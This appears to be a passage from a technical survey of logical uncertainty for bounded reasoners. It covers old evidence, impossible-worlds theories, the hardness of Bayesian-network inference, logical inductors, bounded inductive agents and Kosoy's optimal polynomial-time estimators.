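Philosophers of science came to logical learning through a different puzzle. Astronomers had known since the 1850s that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists counted this in the theory's favour. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that conditionalization cannot explain why evidence that was already known should support the theory. Someone who is already certain of the evidence e has P(e) = 1 and P(e | h) = 1, so Bayes' theorem leaves their credence in the theory h unchanged.

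In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber answered that the physicists had learned a logical fact, namely that the theory implies the evidence. He added "h implies e" to the claims that an agent has credences in. For example, a physicist might give the theory credence 0.2. A true theory of gravity ought to get Mercury right, so the physicist gives "h implies e" a probability of 0.8 if the theory is true, but only 0.2 if it is false. Finding the derivation then raises the physicist's credence in the theory to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5. The added claim is necessary because the physicist already gives no weight to worlds where the theory is true and Mercury moves differently, so ruling them out would change nothing.

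Garber limited each agent to the sentences that matter for its current problem but kept ordinary logic among them. Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that "and", "or" and "not" can combine even a few sentences into tautologies too complicated for anyone to recognise, and Garber's agent has to be certain of them all. Haim Gaifman went further in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), requiring coherence only among a limited stock of sentences, and only as far as deductions within that stock connect them. A reasoner that adds sentences to the stock can discover new connections and may have to revise its credences.

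Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, think that restricting the language misses the main reason people are not logically omniscient. People lack the time and memory to work through many of the claims they can state.

### How obvious a contradiction may be

Hacking placed no conditions on what a person may regard as possible, so someone who has ruled out nothing may hold any credences, including 0.9 in "it is raining" and 0.1 in "it is raining or snowing". Eells complained that people then count as rational as long as they don't notice their own incoherence. Good's theorem is a partial reply, since this person could notice the problem with very little thought. But the theorem is about when to think, and it doesn't limit what someone may believe beforehand.

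Allowing worlds with subtle contradictions while excluding those with blatant ones brings back full omniscience, as Skipper and Bjerring explain. Every long derivation is a chain of short, obvious steps, so a world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false must contain an obvious error in at least one step. The multiplication above, for instance, consists of 16 single-digit products and some additions. Any world with a different answer contains an error in at least one of these steps, so excluding every such world would leave only the correct product.

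Skipper and Bjerring therefore put no limit on how contradictory a world can be, and treat logical competence as something an agent exercises over time. An agent with a budget of n steps can add to each world it considers possible whatever follows from that world's contents within n applications of its inference rules. They prove that if B follows from A within n steps and the agent's credence in A is x, then the agent can reach a credence of at least x in B by reasoning within its budget. Being able to make every short inference no longer makes the agent logically omniscient, because two inferences of n steps each may together need 2n steps, which exceeds the budget.

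Francesco Berto and Mark Jago objected that Skipper and Bjerring's theory describes what an agent can infer, while a theory of rationality ought to specify what it should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that an agent that drew every inference it could would clutter its mind with trivialities, and that choosing among inferences is not a job for a formal theory. Their theory also doesn't specify what credence to have in a claim more than n steps away.

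Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, doubts that impossible worlds describe failures of logical omniscience. A chess player who unwittingly allows a checkmate in two moves knows every move that the opponent can make. It is hard to say what impossible situation the player had in mind, since they never imagined that the opponent's bishop could not move. In Schwarz's view, the player had all the information but failed to put it together, so the theory needs an account of how agents store and retrieve information.

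Sudoku raises a similar problem for Pettigrew, who holds that nobody can rule out every world in which a claim is false without realising they have done so. Someone who has read the clues and understood the rules has ruled out every grid that breaks them. In a properly made puzzle this leaves exactly one grid, yet the person does not know which number goes in the middle square. Pettigrew could reply that the person has not really ruled out the other grids until they have combined the clues. But then he would need to say how much combining is enough, which nobody has managed to do.

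### Bettors who have done the calculation

Anyone who has done the multiplication can take money from the reasoner whose credence is 0.6. If the colleague's number is right, they can buy tickets on it from the reasoner at a little over $60 and collect $100 on each. If it is wrong, they can sell the reasoner tickets at a little under $60 and never have to pay out. Someone who bets on a coin against a person who has seen it land can lose money in the same way. Hacking thought people were at fault only if they would lose to a bettor who knew no more than they did, so he did not regard the reasoner's losses as proof of irrationality.

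The reasoner can protect itself by treating the offer as evidence. A stranger who is eager to sell tickets on the number has probably found that the number is wrong, so the reasoner should lower its credence when it hears the offer. This does not help much if the reasoner cannot refuse the bet. Most people cannot see a coin in the next room, but anyone with enough computing power can do a multiplication, so a reasoner with faster rivals should expect to meet better-informed opponents often.

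Some theories therefore consider only opponents whose computing power is also limited. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) models fair bets on unproved claims and discusses markets whose traders have limited computational resources. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) derives credences from a simulated market in bets on sentences.

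### The cost of staying coherent

Coherence is computationally demanding even in propositional logic, where a coherent agent must give credence 1 to every tautology. Halpern and Pucella note that recognising tautologies is co-NP-complete. This task is as hard as satisfiability, because a formula is a tautology exactly when no assignment satisfies its negation.

Engineers usually store probabilities in Bayesian networks, which record how likely each variable is given the few others that directly influence it. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations, but if each variable depends directly on at most three others, 240 numbers are enough. The hard part is working out what those numbers imply. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in general networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability. This is because a network can represent each variable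 of a logical formula as a fair coin flip and include another variable for whether the formula is true. The probability that the formula is true is above 0 exactly when it is satisfiable.

In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that approximate inference is also NP-hard in general. Sampling gives a good estimate of how likely the formula is to be true, but it can fail when the reasoner has to update on rare evidence. Suppose a network sets a formula's n variables by coin flips and flips another coin, Z. If Z lands heads, an alarm sounds when the formula is true. If Z lands tails, the alarm sounds only when n + 10 further coins all land heads. The reasoner hears the alarm and must estimate the probability that Z landed heads. That probability is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and above 0.999 if at least one assignment satisfies it, so even an estimate that was off by 0.4 would show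 whether the formula is satisfiable.

These results concern the worst case, and inference is fast in many networks that people use. Still, the results mean that a reasoner can store coherent probabilities without knowing what credence they imply for a particular claim. Its uncertainty about that credence is then also logical uncertainty.

### Whether ideal norms apply to bounded reasoners

One response is to keep the ideal theory and accept that real reasoners fall short of it. Jennifer Carr defends ideal norms in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022). According to Lopez-Wild, she argues that bounded theories draw an arbitrary line between limitations because they excuse slow thinking and limited memory but not implicit bias or delusional reasoning.

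David Thorstad replied in *Why Bounded Rationality (in Epistemology)?* (2024) that the line follows an agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the facts about its abilities that stay the same over time. A person's working memory capacity is part of the architecture, but the beliefs held in it at a given moment are not. Thorstad accepts that what is rational then differs between agents. This line would be harder to draw for a superintelligence that could add memory or rewrite its own code, since few of its abilities would be fixed.

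Lopez-Wild sees drawbacks in both positions. The ideal standard counts a careful planner and someone who consults tea leaves as equally irrational, and it gives neither any advice. Thorstad's standard gives no general answer to questions such as whether credences should obey the laws of probability. Lopez-Wild's computability standard falls between the two, since it excuses agents only from what no program could do, however much time and memory it had.

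The standard also excludes some credences that ideal theories permit. De Finetti thought a person should be able to regard a lottery over all the natural numbers as fair, with credence 0 in each number and credence 1 that some number wins. Lopez-Wild proves that no program can compute such credences. Suppose a program reads a description of a set of tickets piece by piece, and at some point has to give a rough estimate of the chance that the winner is in the set. If it has read only that the set contains every number up to a million, the right answer could still be 1, if the set contains every number, or 0, if the set stops at a million.

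Conditionalization is not always computable either, and Lopez-Wild leaves open what should replace it in those cases. *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) uses the same mathematics to study how such agents converge on the truth as data accumulate.

The middle position is still too strict for a reasoner with a deadline. A program can do any multiplication and fill in any truth table, so the limits of computability don't justify a credence of 0.6 in a claim about a product. Only a time limit would justify it, and time limits vary between agents in just the way Carr objects to.

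### Which numbers to have

The looser theories allow a bounded reasoner to have credences between 0 and 1 in logical claims, but they place few constraints on what those credences should be. In the multiplication example, the reasoner treated all ten last digits as equally likely if the colleague was wrong. But errors in long multiplication are often carrying mistakes, which leave the last digit correct. A second reasoner with the same credence of 0.6 in the colleague's answer might therefore give 0.3 to the answer being wrong with the correct last digit, and 0.1 to all other errors. The same check would raise its credence only to 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. The first reasoner would then buy the $80 ticket and the second would decline it, though both were coherent throughout and updated correctly.

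MacFie expects some of this subjectivity to remain in any such theory. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger predicted in 1993 that journals would one day publish "semi-rigorous" results, each with a probability that it is true and an estimate of what it would cost to establish it with certainty. MacFie points out that such probabilities would be partly subjective.

*Testing for Priors* (Lopez-Wild, 2026) offers a computable procedure for statisticians who are unsure which prior (starting distribution) represents their beliefs. The procedure can lead to more than one prior with a good claim to represent those beliefs. It addresses problems in statistics, where the uncertainty is largely empirical.

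The two reasoners in the multiplication example could settle their disagreement by looking at the colleague's past mistakes, if there were enough of them. A reasoner studying an unfamiliar hostile program may have no comparable record. It would need some other basis for its credence, possibly how hard the question is for any reasoner with the same computing budget.

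## Logical induction and its extension to decisions

Both reasoners in the multiplication example were coherent, and none of the theories so far gives a reason to prefer one's credences to the other's. Garrabrant and colleagues narrow the choice by requiring that, in the long run, no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from the reasoner's credences while risking only a limited amount. They call an algorithm that meets this requirement a logical inductor, and they proved that such algorithms exist. If this requirement determined a single credence for every logical claim, a reasoner that lacked only computing power could never be deeply uncertain.

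### Sentences as shares

The theory describes the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market that opens every day, forever. Each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each share and has to buy or sell at that price. These prices are its credences, so if it posts 10 cents for "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", it has credence 0.1 in that sentence.

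A theorem prover, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the deductive process, releases theorems day by day. In their standard example, by day n it has released every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner must find good prices for the other sentences before the process proves or disproves them.

Traders try to make money from the prices. A trader is a program that takes the day number n and outputs a rule for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices through that day. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader can make money without determining whether any sentence is true. For example, if a sentence costs 40 cents and its double negation costs 45 cents, a trader can buy the sentence, sell the double negation, and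 keep the 5 cents whatever the sentence means.

### The criterion

Most shares are still unsettled on any given day, so the definition values them using a set of worlds, similar to those Hacking and Pettigrew use. A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if its labels are consistent with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and if every theorem released by day n is labelled true. A plausible world may contain contradictions that the deductive process has not yet exposed.

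Let P_i(φ) be the price of sentence φ on day i, and let T_i(φ) be the number of φ-shares that the trader buys that day, with a negative number for sales. Let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in world W and 0 if it is false. The trader's net worth on day n, according to W, is

V_n(W) = the sum, over all days i ≤ n and all sentences φ, of T_i(φ) × (W(φ) − P_i(φ)).

The trader exploits the market if the values V_n(W), over every day n and every world W plausible on day n, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

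Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process releases the theorem on day 10, then through day 9 the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and the trader is down by as much as $4.50 in those worlds. From day 10, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader's net worth grows by 50 cents a day without end. The trader exploits the market because its net worth grows without limit while its losses never exceed $4.50.

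A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two such sentences is true. A trader that buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten shares of the other at 30 cents spends $5. Once the deductive process releases that theorem, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

This criterion is weaker than the rule against Dutch books because it covers only traders that compute efficiently and rules out only winnings that grow without limit. If the reasoner in the first example had corrected its price on day 10, the trader would have made $4.50 and the reasoner could still have been a logical inductor. So a bettor who has done a multiplication can win some money from a logical inductor that has not done it.

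### How to build one

The construction has four parts:

1. A list of traders. The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. It runs each program for up to its limit and treats it as making no trade if it has not produced a valid instruction by then. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list.
2. Budgets. For each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy of each trader that can never be down by more than $b in any plausible world. It shrinks trades that might exceed the budget and shuts the copy down if the original trader would have lost $b or more.
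3. A trading firm. The algorithm adds the copies together into one large trader. The copy of trader k with budget b gets weight 2^(−k−b), and trader k joins on day k, so that each day's sum is finite. With these weights the whole firm can never lose more than $2.
4. A market maker. Each day the algorithm looks at what the firm would do at every possible set of prices, then picks prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

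The last step relies on Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which implies that any continuous rule for moving points within a cube leaves at least one point where it was. Here each point is a set of prices between $0 and $1. The rule raises the price of each share by the number of shares the firm wants to buy, or lowers it by the number the firm wants to sell, but keeps every price between $0 and $1. At prices the rule does not change, the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it cannot profit in any world. These prices may be irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through rational ones until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, which keeps its total gain over all days below $1.

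If some efficient trader exploited this market, the firm would exploit it too, because the firm holds a fixed fraction of that trader's position and its other members can lose at most $2 in total. But the firm can never make $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

An invented example with two traders shows how a price is set. When a sentence's price is p dollars, trader A wants to buy 0.3 − p shares and trader B wants to buy 0.7 − p. If A is first on the list, B is second, and neither is near the limit of its budgets, their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. The firm then wants to buy (0.3 − p)/2 + (0.7 − p)/4 shares, which is zero when p is about 0.43, so the price is 43 cents. If A then loses money on sentences like this one, its copies shut down one after another. Each dollar of losses roughly halves A's weight, and the price moves towards 70 cents, the most B would pay.

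Brouwer's theorem needs a continuous rule, so the definition requires traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. This matters for sentences about the market itself, such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If traders could buy a fixed amount at any price below 50 cents and sell a fixed amount at any other price, no price would balance the market. If their orders shift gradually from buying to selling, some price does. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a daily sequence of such sentences, a logical inductor's prices approach 50 cents, and that no efficient trader can find a bias in them. The program G, which defeats any program meant to compute perfect credences, relies on the same kind of self-reference. A logical inductor does not contradict that result, since its credences in theorems reach 1 only in the limit.

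### Digits of pi that nobody has computed

In the paper's main example, sentence n is the claim that a particular digit of pi is a 7. The Ackermann function gives the digit's position, which grows so fast with n that for n = 4 it is already much too long to write out. A program can write down the sentence quickly, but computing the digit takes vastly longer than n days. The reasoner must still post a price for sentence n on day n.

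Suppose the price is 5 cents on infinitely many of these days, and a trader buys a share each time. If about one digit in ten is a 7, the average share eventually pays 10 cents, so the trader makes 5 cents a share. If the price is instead 15 cents on infinitely many days, the trader can sell, again making 5 cents a share on average. Either way, its profits would grow without limit, which the criterion rules out. The price of sentence n on day n must therefore approach 10 cents as n grows. Once the deductive process has settled the digit, the price of that sentence moves to $0 or $1.

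The argument assumes that the digits look random to the traders, meaning that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite selection of the sentences in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Nobody has proved this about pi. If 7s instead made up 30% of the digits in some group that an efficient program could recognise, traders would push the price within that group to 30 cents. So a logical inductor's credence depends on which patterns efficient programs can find, and it approaches one in ten when there is no pattern they can use.

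The trader also has to control its risk. If it bought a share every day while waiting for the digits, its possible losses would grow without limit and it would not count as exploiting the market. In the proof, it therefore never holds more than one unsettled share in total. It can still trade infinitely often because each digit is eventually settled, but these digits are so remote that the waits between trades are extremely long. Garrabrant and colleagues chose such traders because they make the proofs easy, and note that cleverer ones could profit sooner.

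### What follows from the criterion

The researchers collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed logical inductors to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation by efficient traders, and then showed that ten others follow. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

The price of each sentence converges. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and make 20 cents on every swing. The limiting prices are also coherent, so in the limit the reasoner is logically omniscient.

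Credences in sentences that the axioms leave undecided never approach 0 or 1. A trader with $1 can buy one share of such a sentence when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price went to zero, the trader would accumulate unlimited shares for at most $1 in total. The sentence is true in some plausible worlds, so the trader's possible winnings would have no upper bound.

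A program that only searches for proofs also reaches the right credence in every theorem eventually, but a logical inductor can recognise patterns before the proofs arrive. Imagine a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although this general fact cannot be proved from the axioms. For any particular input n, someone could prove it by running the program, but that might take a million years. A logical inductor's price for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 by day n, provided an efficient program can list the sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy began to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

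The same holds for relations between sentences. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to total $1 even while nobody can tell which is true. If each price were 40 cents, a trader could sell one of each for $1.20 and would eventually pay out only $1.

Turing's halting proof does not rule out useful credences about whether programs halt. For any efficiently listed series of programs that never halt, and any computable time limit, however long, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to "program n halts within the limit" approaches zero as n grows.

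Prices are calibrated in the sense that, among sentences priced at about 80 cents on the day they come up, the share that are true approaches about 80% if it approaches any limit. It may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series in which one far-out digit of pi decides the truth of the first sentence, another digit decides the next 10, another the next 100, and so on. A credence near 0.5 is right for each sentence, yet a reasoner may see a billion true sentences in a row, and its record will look badly calibrated for a long time. The average error goes to zero if an efficient program can find out how earlier sentences turned out before the next price is due.

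Finally, a logical inductor's current credences agree with the ones it expects to have later. If it priced a sentence at 30 cents and expected the price to average 50 cents next week, a trader could buy now and sell then for an expected profit. So prices eventually stop drifting predictably, and some rules for when to stop thinking use this property. A related theorem shows, roughly, that if the inductor supposes its later credence in a claim will be at least 0.95, then its current credence in the claim, under that supposition, is also at least 0.95. The formal version allows for self-referential sentences, where a reasoner can foresee that its later credence will be wrong.

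### What the criterion does not guarantee

All of these theorems describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity, and no program can compute in general how long convergence takes. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any level below $1, and give a day by which the theorem's price would be above that level. Someone could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the price against the predicted deadlines. If the sentence is a theorem, the search would succeed. If it is not, the price would stay below some level short of $1 and eventually miss a deadline. No program can do this for every sentence, so no program can compute the deadlines. Particular sequences may still converge quickly.

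A logical inductor's prices can also be completely wrong for any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. A logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if someone set every price to zero on day 23, or if every price were nonsense for the first trillion years. A reasoner therefore can't infer from meeting the criterion whether today's prices are any good.

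The early prices of the algorithm described above depend on arbitrary choices. If trader B came first on the list and trader A second, the firm's demand would be (0.7 − p)/2 + (0.3 − p)/4 shares, and the price would be about 57 cents instead of 43. There is no logical reason to prefer either order. The list could put shorter programs first, but which programs are shorter depends on the programming language.

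The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To test a set of prices, it checks every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm trades that day. With 400 sentences there can be 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of operations Lloyd thought the universe could have performed. "Logical Induction" says that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. It compares them with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out in full but resembles practical methods that combine the forecasts of many models. It suggests that a version with a limited subject and a small set of fast traders might work well, but leaves this for others to try.

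Even an ideal logical inductor cannot concentrate on the question that matters, so the defender in the network example cannot tell it to work on whether the hostile program will attack through the mail server. It is also hard to see why the inductor assigns a particular price. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the work, that the way a logical inductor updates its credences is not very transparent.

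### From credences to choices

An obvious way to make decisions with a logical inductor is to use its prices as probabilities and maximise expected value. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain a problem with this that Scott Garrabrant had pointed out. If an agent never chooses an option, no bet on what the option would have yielded ever pays out, so an estimate that is far too low may never rise. The agent could solve this by sometimes choosing at random, but Oesterheld and his coauthors do not think a theory of rationality should require that.

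Their own theory requires no credences in sentences, only estimates of the rewards from the agent's choices. They introduce it with a choice between two options. One gives a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1, and the other gives a certain reward of 0.6. Under standard Bayesian theory, the agent should work out the digit and then choose, but it can't do this if the digit is too hard to compute. If nobody with the agent's resources can predict such digits better than chance, taking the 0.6 seems plainly right.

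Oesterheld and colleagues ask what an agent should learn over an endless series of choices of this kind. They do not try to prove that a rational agent must take the 0.6 in a single choice, because they think no theory could tell every bounded agent how best to use a fixed amount of computing on any given problem. In round t, one option pays the digit in position 2^t and the other pays a known amount, here always 0.6. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the agent sees only the payoff of the option it takes.

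### Promises and tests

In every round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the payoff it will receive. A hypothesis is a rival program that recommends an option and promises a payoff in each round. It outpromises the agent in a round if its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of the actual payoff minus the promised payoff over the rounds in which the agent tests it.

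An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, relative to a given collection of hypotheses, if it meets two conditions:

1. It does not overestimate. The average of its estimates minus its payoffs, over the first T rounds, goes to zero or below as T grows.
2. It covers every hypothesis in the collection. Either the hypothesis outpromises the agent in only finitely many rounds, or its record, checked in the rounds when it outpromises the agent, falls without limit.

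In other words, the agent may ignore a program that keeps promising more than the agent expects only if tests keep showing that the program does not deliver. Here is how three hypotheses fare in the example with the sure 0.6, assuming that the digits are unpredictable and average 0.5:

| Recommended option | Promise | Average change in record per test | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sure payment | 0.6 | 0 | Estimate at least 0.6 in all but finitely many rounds |
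| The digit | 0.49 | +0.01 | Estimate at least 0.49 in all but finitely many rounds |
| The digit | 0.9 | −0.4 | Keep testing it for as long as it outpromises the agent |

The sure payment always equals the 0.6 promised by the hypothesis that recommends it, so that hypothesis's record never falls and the agent cannot keep rejecting it. The agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.6 from some round onwards. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, its average payoff must also reach 0.6. Betting on the digits pays only 0.5 on average, so the agent must take the sure payment in nearly every round.

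If the sure payment were 0.4, the record of the hypothesis promising 0.49 would rise as the agent tested it, so the agent's estimates would have to be at least 0.49. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on would push the estimates towards 0.5, and the agent's average reward could match those estimates only if it chose the digit in nearly every round.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and, in each round, bids the smaller of its balance and the payoff it promises. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the payoff. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual payoff.

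Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) in round n for hypothesis number i. The sum of 1/n has no upper limit, so even a hypothesis that has lost everything can eventually bid again. But the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero. Since the agent's total overestimate cannot exceed the total allowances paid, its average overestimate also shrinks towards zero.

The agent loses little by running these tests. Suppose the hypothesis that promises 0.9 for the digit is number 1 on the list. Its allowances over the first million rounds add up to about 14. Once the hypothesis that recommends the sure payment has 0.6 in its account, a rival must bid at least 0.6 to win, and it loses at least 0.1 on average each time it pays that much for a digit. The hypothesis that promises 0.9 can therefore win only about 150 of the first million rounds, and the agent takes the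 0.6 in nearly all the others.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If the agent had only as much computing time as the programs in the collection, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a payoff of 1. The agent would never test that program and so would not cover it. A superintelligence could thus satisfy the criterion for programs that need less computing time than it has, but not for every program as powerful as itself.

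### What the agent is sure to earn

The main guarantee applies when, in each round, an efficient program can identify an option and compute a minimum amount that it will pay. In the long run, the agent's average payoff will be at least the average of those amounts. The same holds for options whose payoffs programs with the agent's resources cannot distinguish from random ones, with mean payoffs in place of guaranteed minimums. The agent therefore comes to treat unpredictable digits like coin flips, and nobody can keep taking money from it if it could have chosen a sure amount instead.

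The guarantee also covers problems that refer to the agent itself. In one such problem, the first option always pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's own program takes the first and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was about to take, and would then have a reason to take the other. An agent that meets the criterion learns to take the first option, because the second has paid nothing each time the agent tried it.

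The guarantee is weaker against other agents. When two such agents play a game repeatedly, each is sure to average at least its maximin payoff, the most it could secure with a fixed move whatever the other does. Many outcomes above that level are possible, and the criterion does not determine which one occurs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate, the two agents can settle into cooperation or into many other patterns.

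### One irreversible choice

An agent can satisfy every condition of this theory and still choose badly in any particular round. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a rational agent must eventually bet at even odds on remote binary digits of pi but need not do so from the start. If an agent bets on such digits every day, a few early mistakes hardly affect its average result.

A choice that cannot be undone does not fit this setting. The theory assumes that another round always follows, that no payoff is worse than 0, and that the agent should aim only for the best payoff in the current round. The theory also requires experiments. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high payoff from some drastic action, the agent can reject it only by repeatedly taking the action and seeing what happens. An agent that an experiment could destroy needs some other reason to reject the hypothesis.

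Logical inductors have the same weakness in a different form. They assign a precise credence to every sentence every day, so a reasoner using one would always have a single number for calculating expected value. In the network example, the specialised defence has the higher expected value if the credence that the program will attack through the mail server is above 0.55. Suppose A and B from the earlier illustration are the only traders who trade on that sentence. If A is first on the list, the credence is 0.43 and the defender builds the general defence. If B is first, it is 0.57 and the defender builds the specialised one. Over a long series of similar programs whose behaviour became known, the traders' gains and losses would make the order of the list matter less and less. But a defender who faces one such program, and has one network to lose, has to act on a credence that depends partly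 on that order.

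## Probabilities relative to a computing budget

A logical inductor's credences become good eventually, but the defender in the network example needs to know whether a credence is good now. Some theories instead fix a computing budget and identify the credences that do best on average over a class of similar questions. For some classes, the best credence is a single number strictly between 0 and 1, even though every question in the class has a definite answer.

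### Bits that no efficient program can predict

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one. Suppose a generator turns a 512-bit seed into a million bits. Someone with unlimited computing power who saw the first 1,000 bits of output could try every seed. Almost certainly only one would produce those bits, and running the generator on it would give all the rest. But there are 2⁵¹² seeds, or about 10¹⁵⁴, so trying them all would take more steps than Lloyd thought the universe could have performed.

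Cryptographers define a secure generator using tests, which are programs that read a string and accept or reject it. A test's advantage is the difference in how often it accepts strings from two sources. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other fixed positive power of 1/k as the seed length k grows. A generator is secure if its output is computationally indistinguishable from coin flips.

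No efficient program can predict the next bit of a secure generator noticeably better than a coin flip. Suppose a program could read the first 1,000 bits and guess the next one correctly 51% of the time. A test could then run this program on the first 1,000 bits of a string and accept if the guess matches the next bit. The test would accept 51% of the generator's strings but 50% of strings made by flipping coins. Its advantage would be 0.01, which is too large for the generator to be secure. Andrew Yao proved the converse in 1982, that if no efficient program can predict any next bit, the output passes every efficient test.

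So 1/2 is the best credence an efficient reasoner can have in the claim that the next bit is 1. One way to score a credence is by its squared error, the square of its difference from the truth (1 or 0). A reasoner that always has credence 1/2 scores 0.25. One with credence 0.6 scores 0.26 on average, because it loses more on the zeros than it gains on the ones. Varying the credence from case to case does not help either, since no efficient program can tell when to raise it.

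This argument assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby showed that they exist exactly when one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient program can find an input that produces a given output, except in a negligible share of cases. The existence of such functions implies that P ≠ NP, but the converse is not known to hold. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not rule out one-way functions, because they only have to resist polynomial-time programs and the new 3-SAT algorithms take longer than polynomial time.

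### The best estimate within a time limit

Most logical questions fall somewhere between easy and hopeless, and a little computation improves the probabilities we assign to their answers. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gives the example of a car with the number plate 7614829. A friend who is plainly guessing offers 10 to 1 that the number is composite. About 6% of numbers this size are prime. This one is odd, which doubles the chance that it is prime, and it is not a multiple of 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and 5/4 respectively. Kosoy puts the result at about 22%, so a $1 bet that the number is prime has an expected profit of about $1.42.

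The bet loses, because 7,614,829 = 271 × 28,099. A reasoner with more time could have kept dividing by larger primes. Its credence would have risen to over 60% by the time it had tried every prime below 271, then dropped to zero when it tried 271. The 60% credence would have been further from the truth than the 22%, but right for its budget, because more than 60% of numbers of about this size with no prime factor below 271 are prime.

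Kosoy's theory makes this idea precise. It considers a yes-or-no problem together with a probability distribution over instances of each size k. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to instance x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator is a program that reads x and outputs a number. A polynomial-time estimator P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + a negligible amount.

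It follows that no efficient program can detect a pattern in an optimal estimator's errors. Suppose an efficient program S, with outputs between −1 and 1, detects one, meaning that the average of (P(x) − f(x)) × S(x) is some number c other than 0. Subtracting c × S(x) from each estimate would then lower the average squared error by at least c². Since P is optimal, c² must be negligible.

Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under some technical conditions, they are calibrated up to a small error. If two properties cannot both hold, the sum of their estimators is an optimal estimator for whether either holds. Conditional probabilities also work as expected. If one-way functions exist, there are problems for which always answering 1/2 is optimal even though the instance determines the answer.

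Optimal estimators are also essentially unique. Suppose P and Q are both optimal. The squared error of their average, (P + Q)/2, is lower than the mean of their squared errors by (P − Q)²/4. If P and Q often differed noticeably, their average would be a noticeably better estimator, so neither could be optimal. Two reasoners with the same budget, problem and distribution should therefore agree on nearly every instance. The theories of coherence did not imply such agreement between the two reasoners who checked the multiplication.

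Kosoy proves two general existence theorems, using a looser standard for how small the gap between estimators must be. One is that every problem has an optimal estimator if the program may receive a short extra input, called advice, that depends only on the size of the instance. The proof is almost trivial, since the advice can be the best short program for that size, even if nobody has a way to find that program.

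The other theorem applies to problems where a program can efficiently produce random instances together with unbiased estimates of their answers. For example, someone who picks a random number and applies a one-way function to it already knows the answer to the question of what went into the function. The estimator generates many such pairs of questions and answers, runs every program up to a certain short length on them, and uses the program with the smallest total error. This is ordinary machine learning with programs as the hypotheses. The defender in the network example could do the same only if it could produce realistic hostile programs whose behaviour it already knew.

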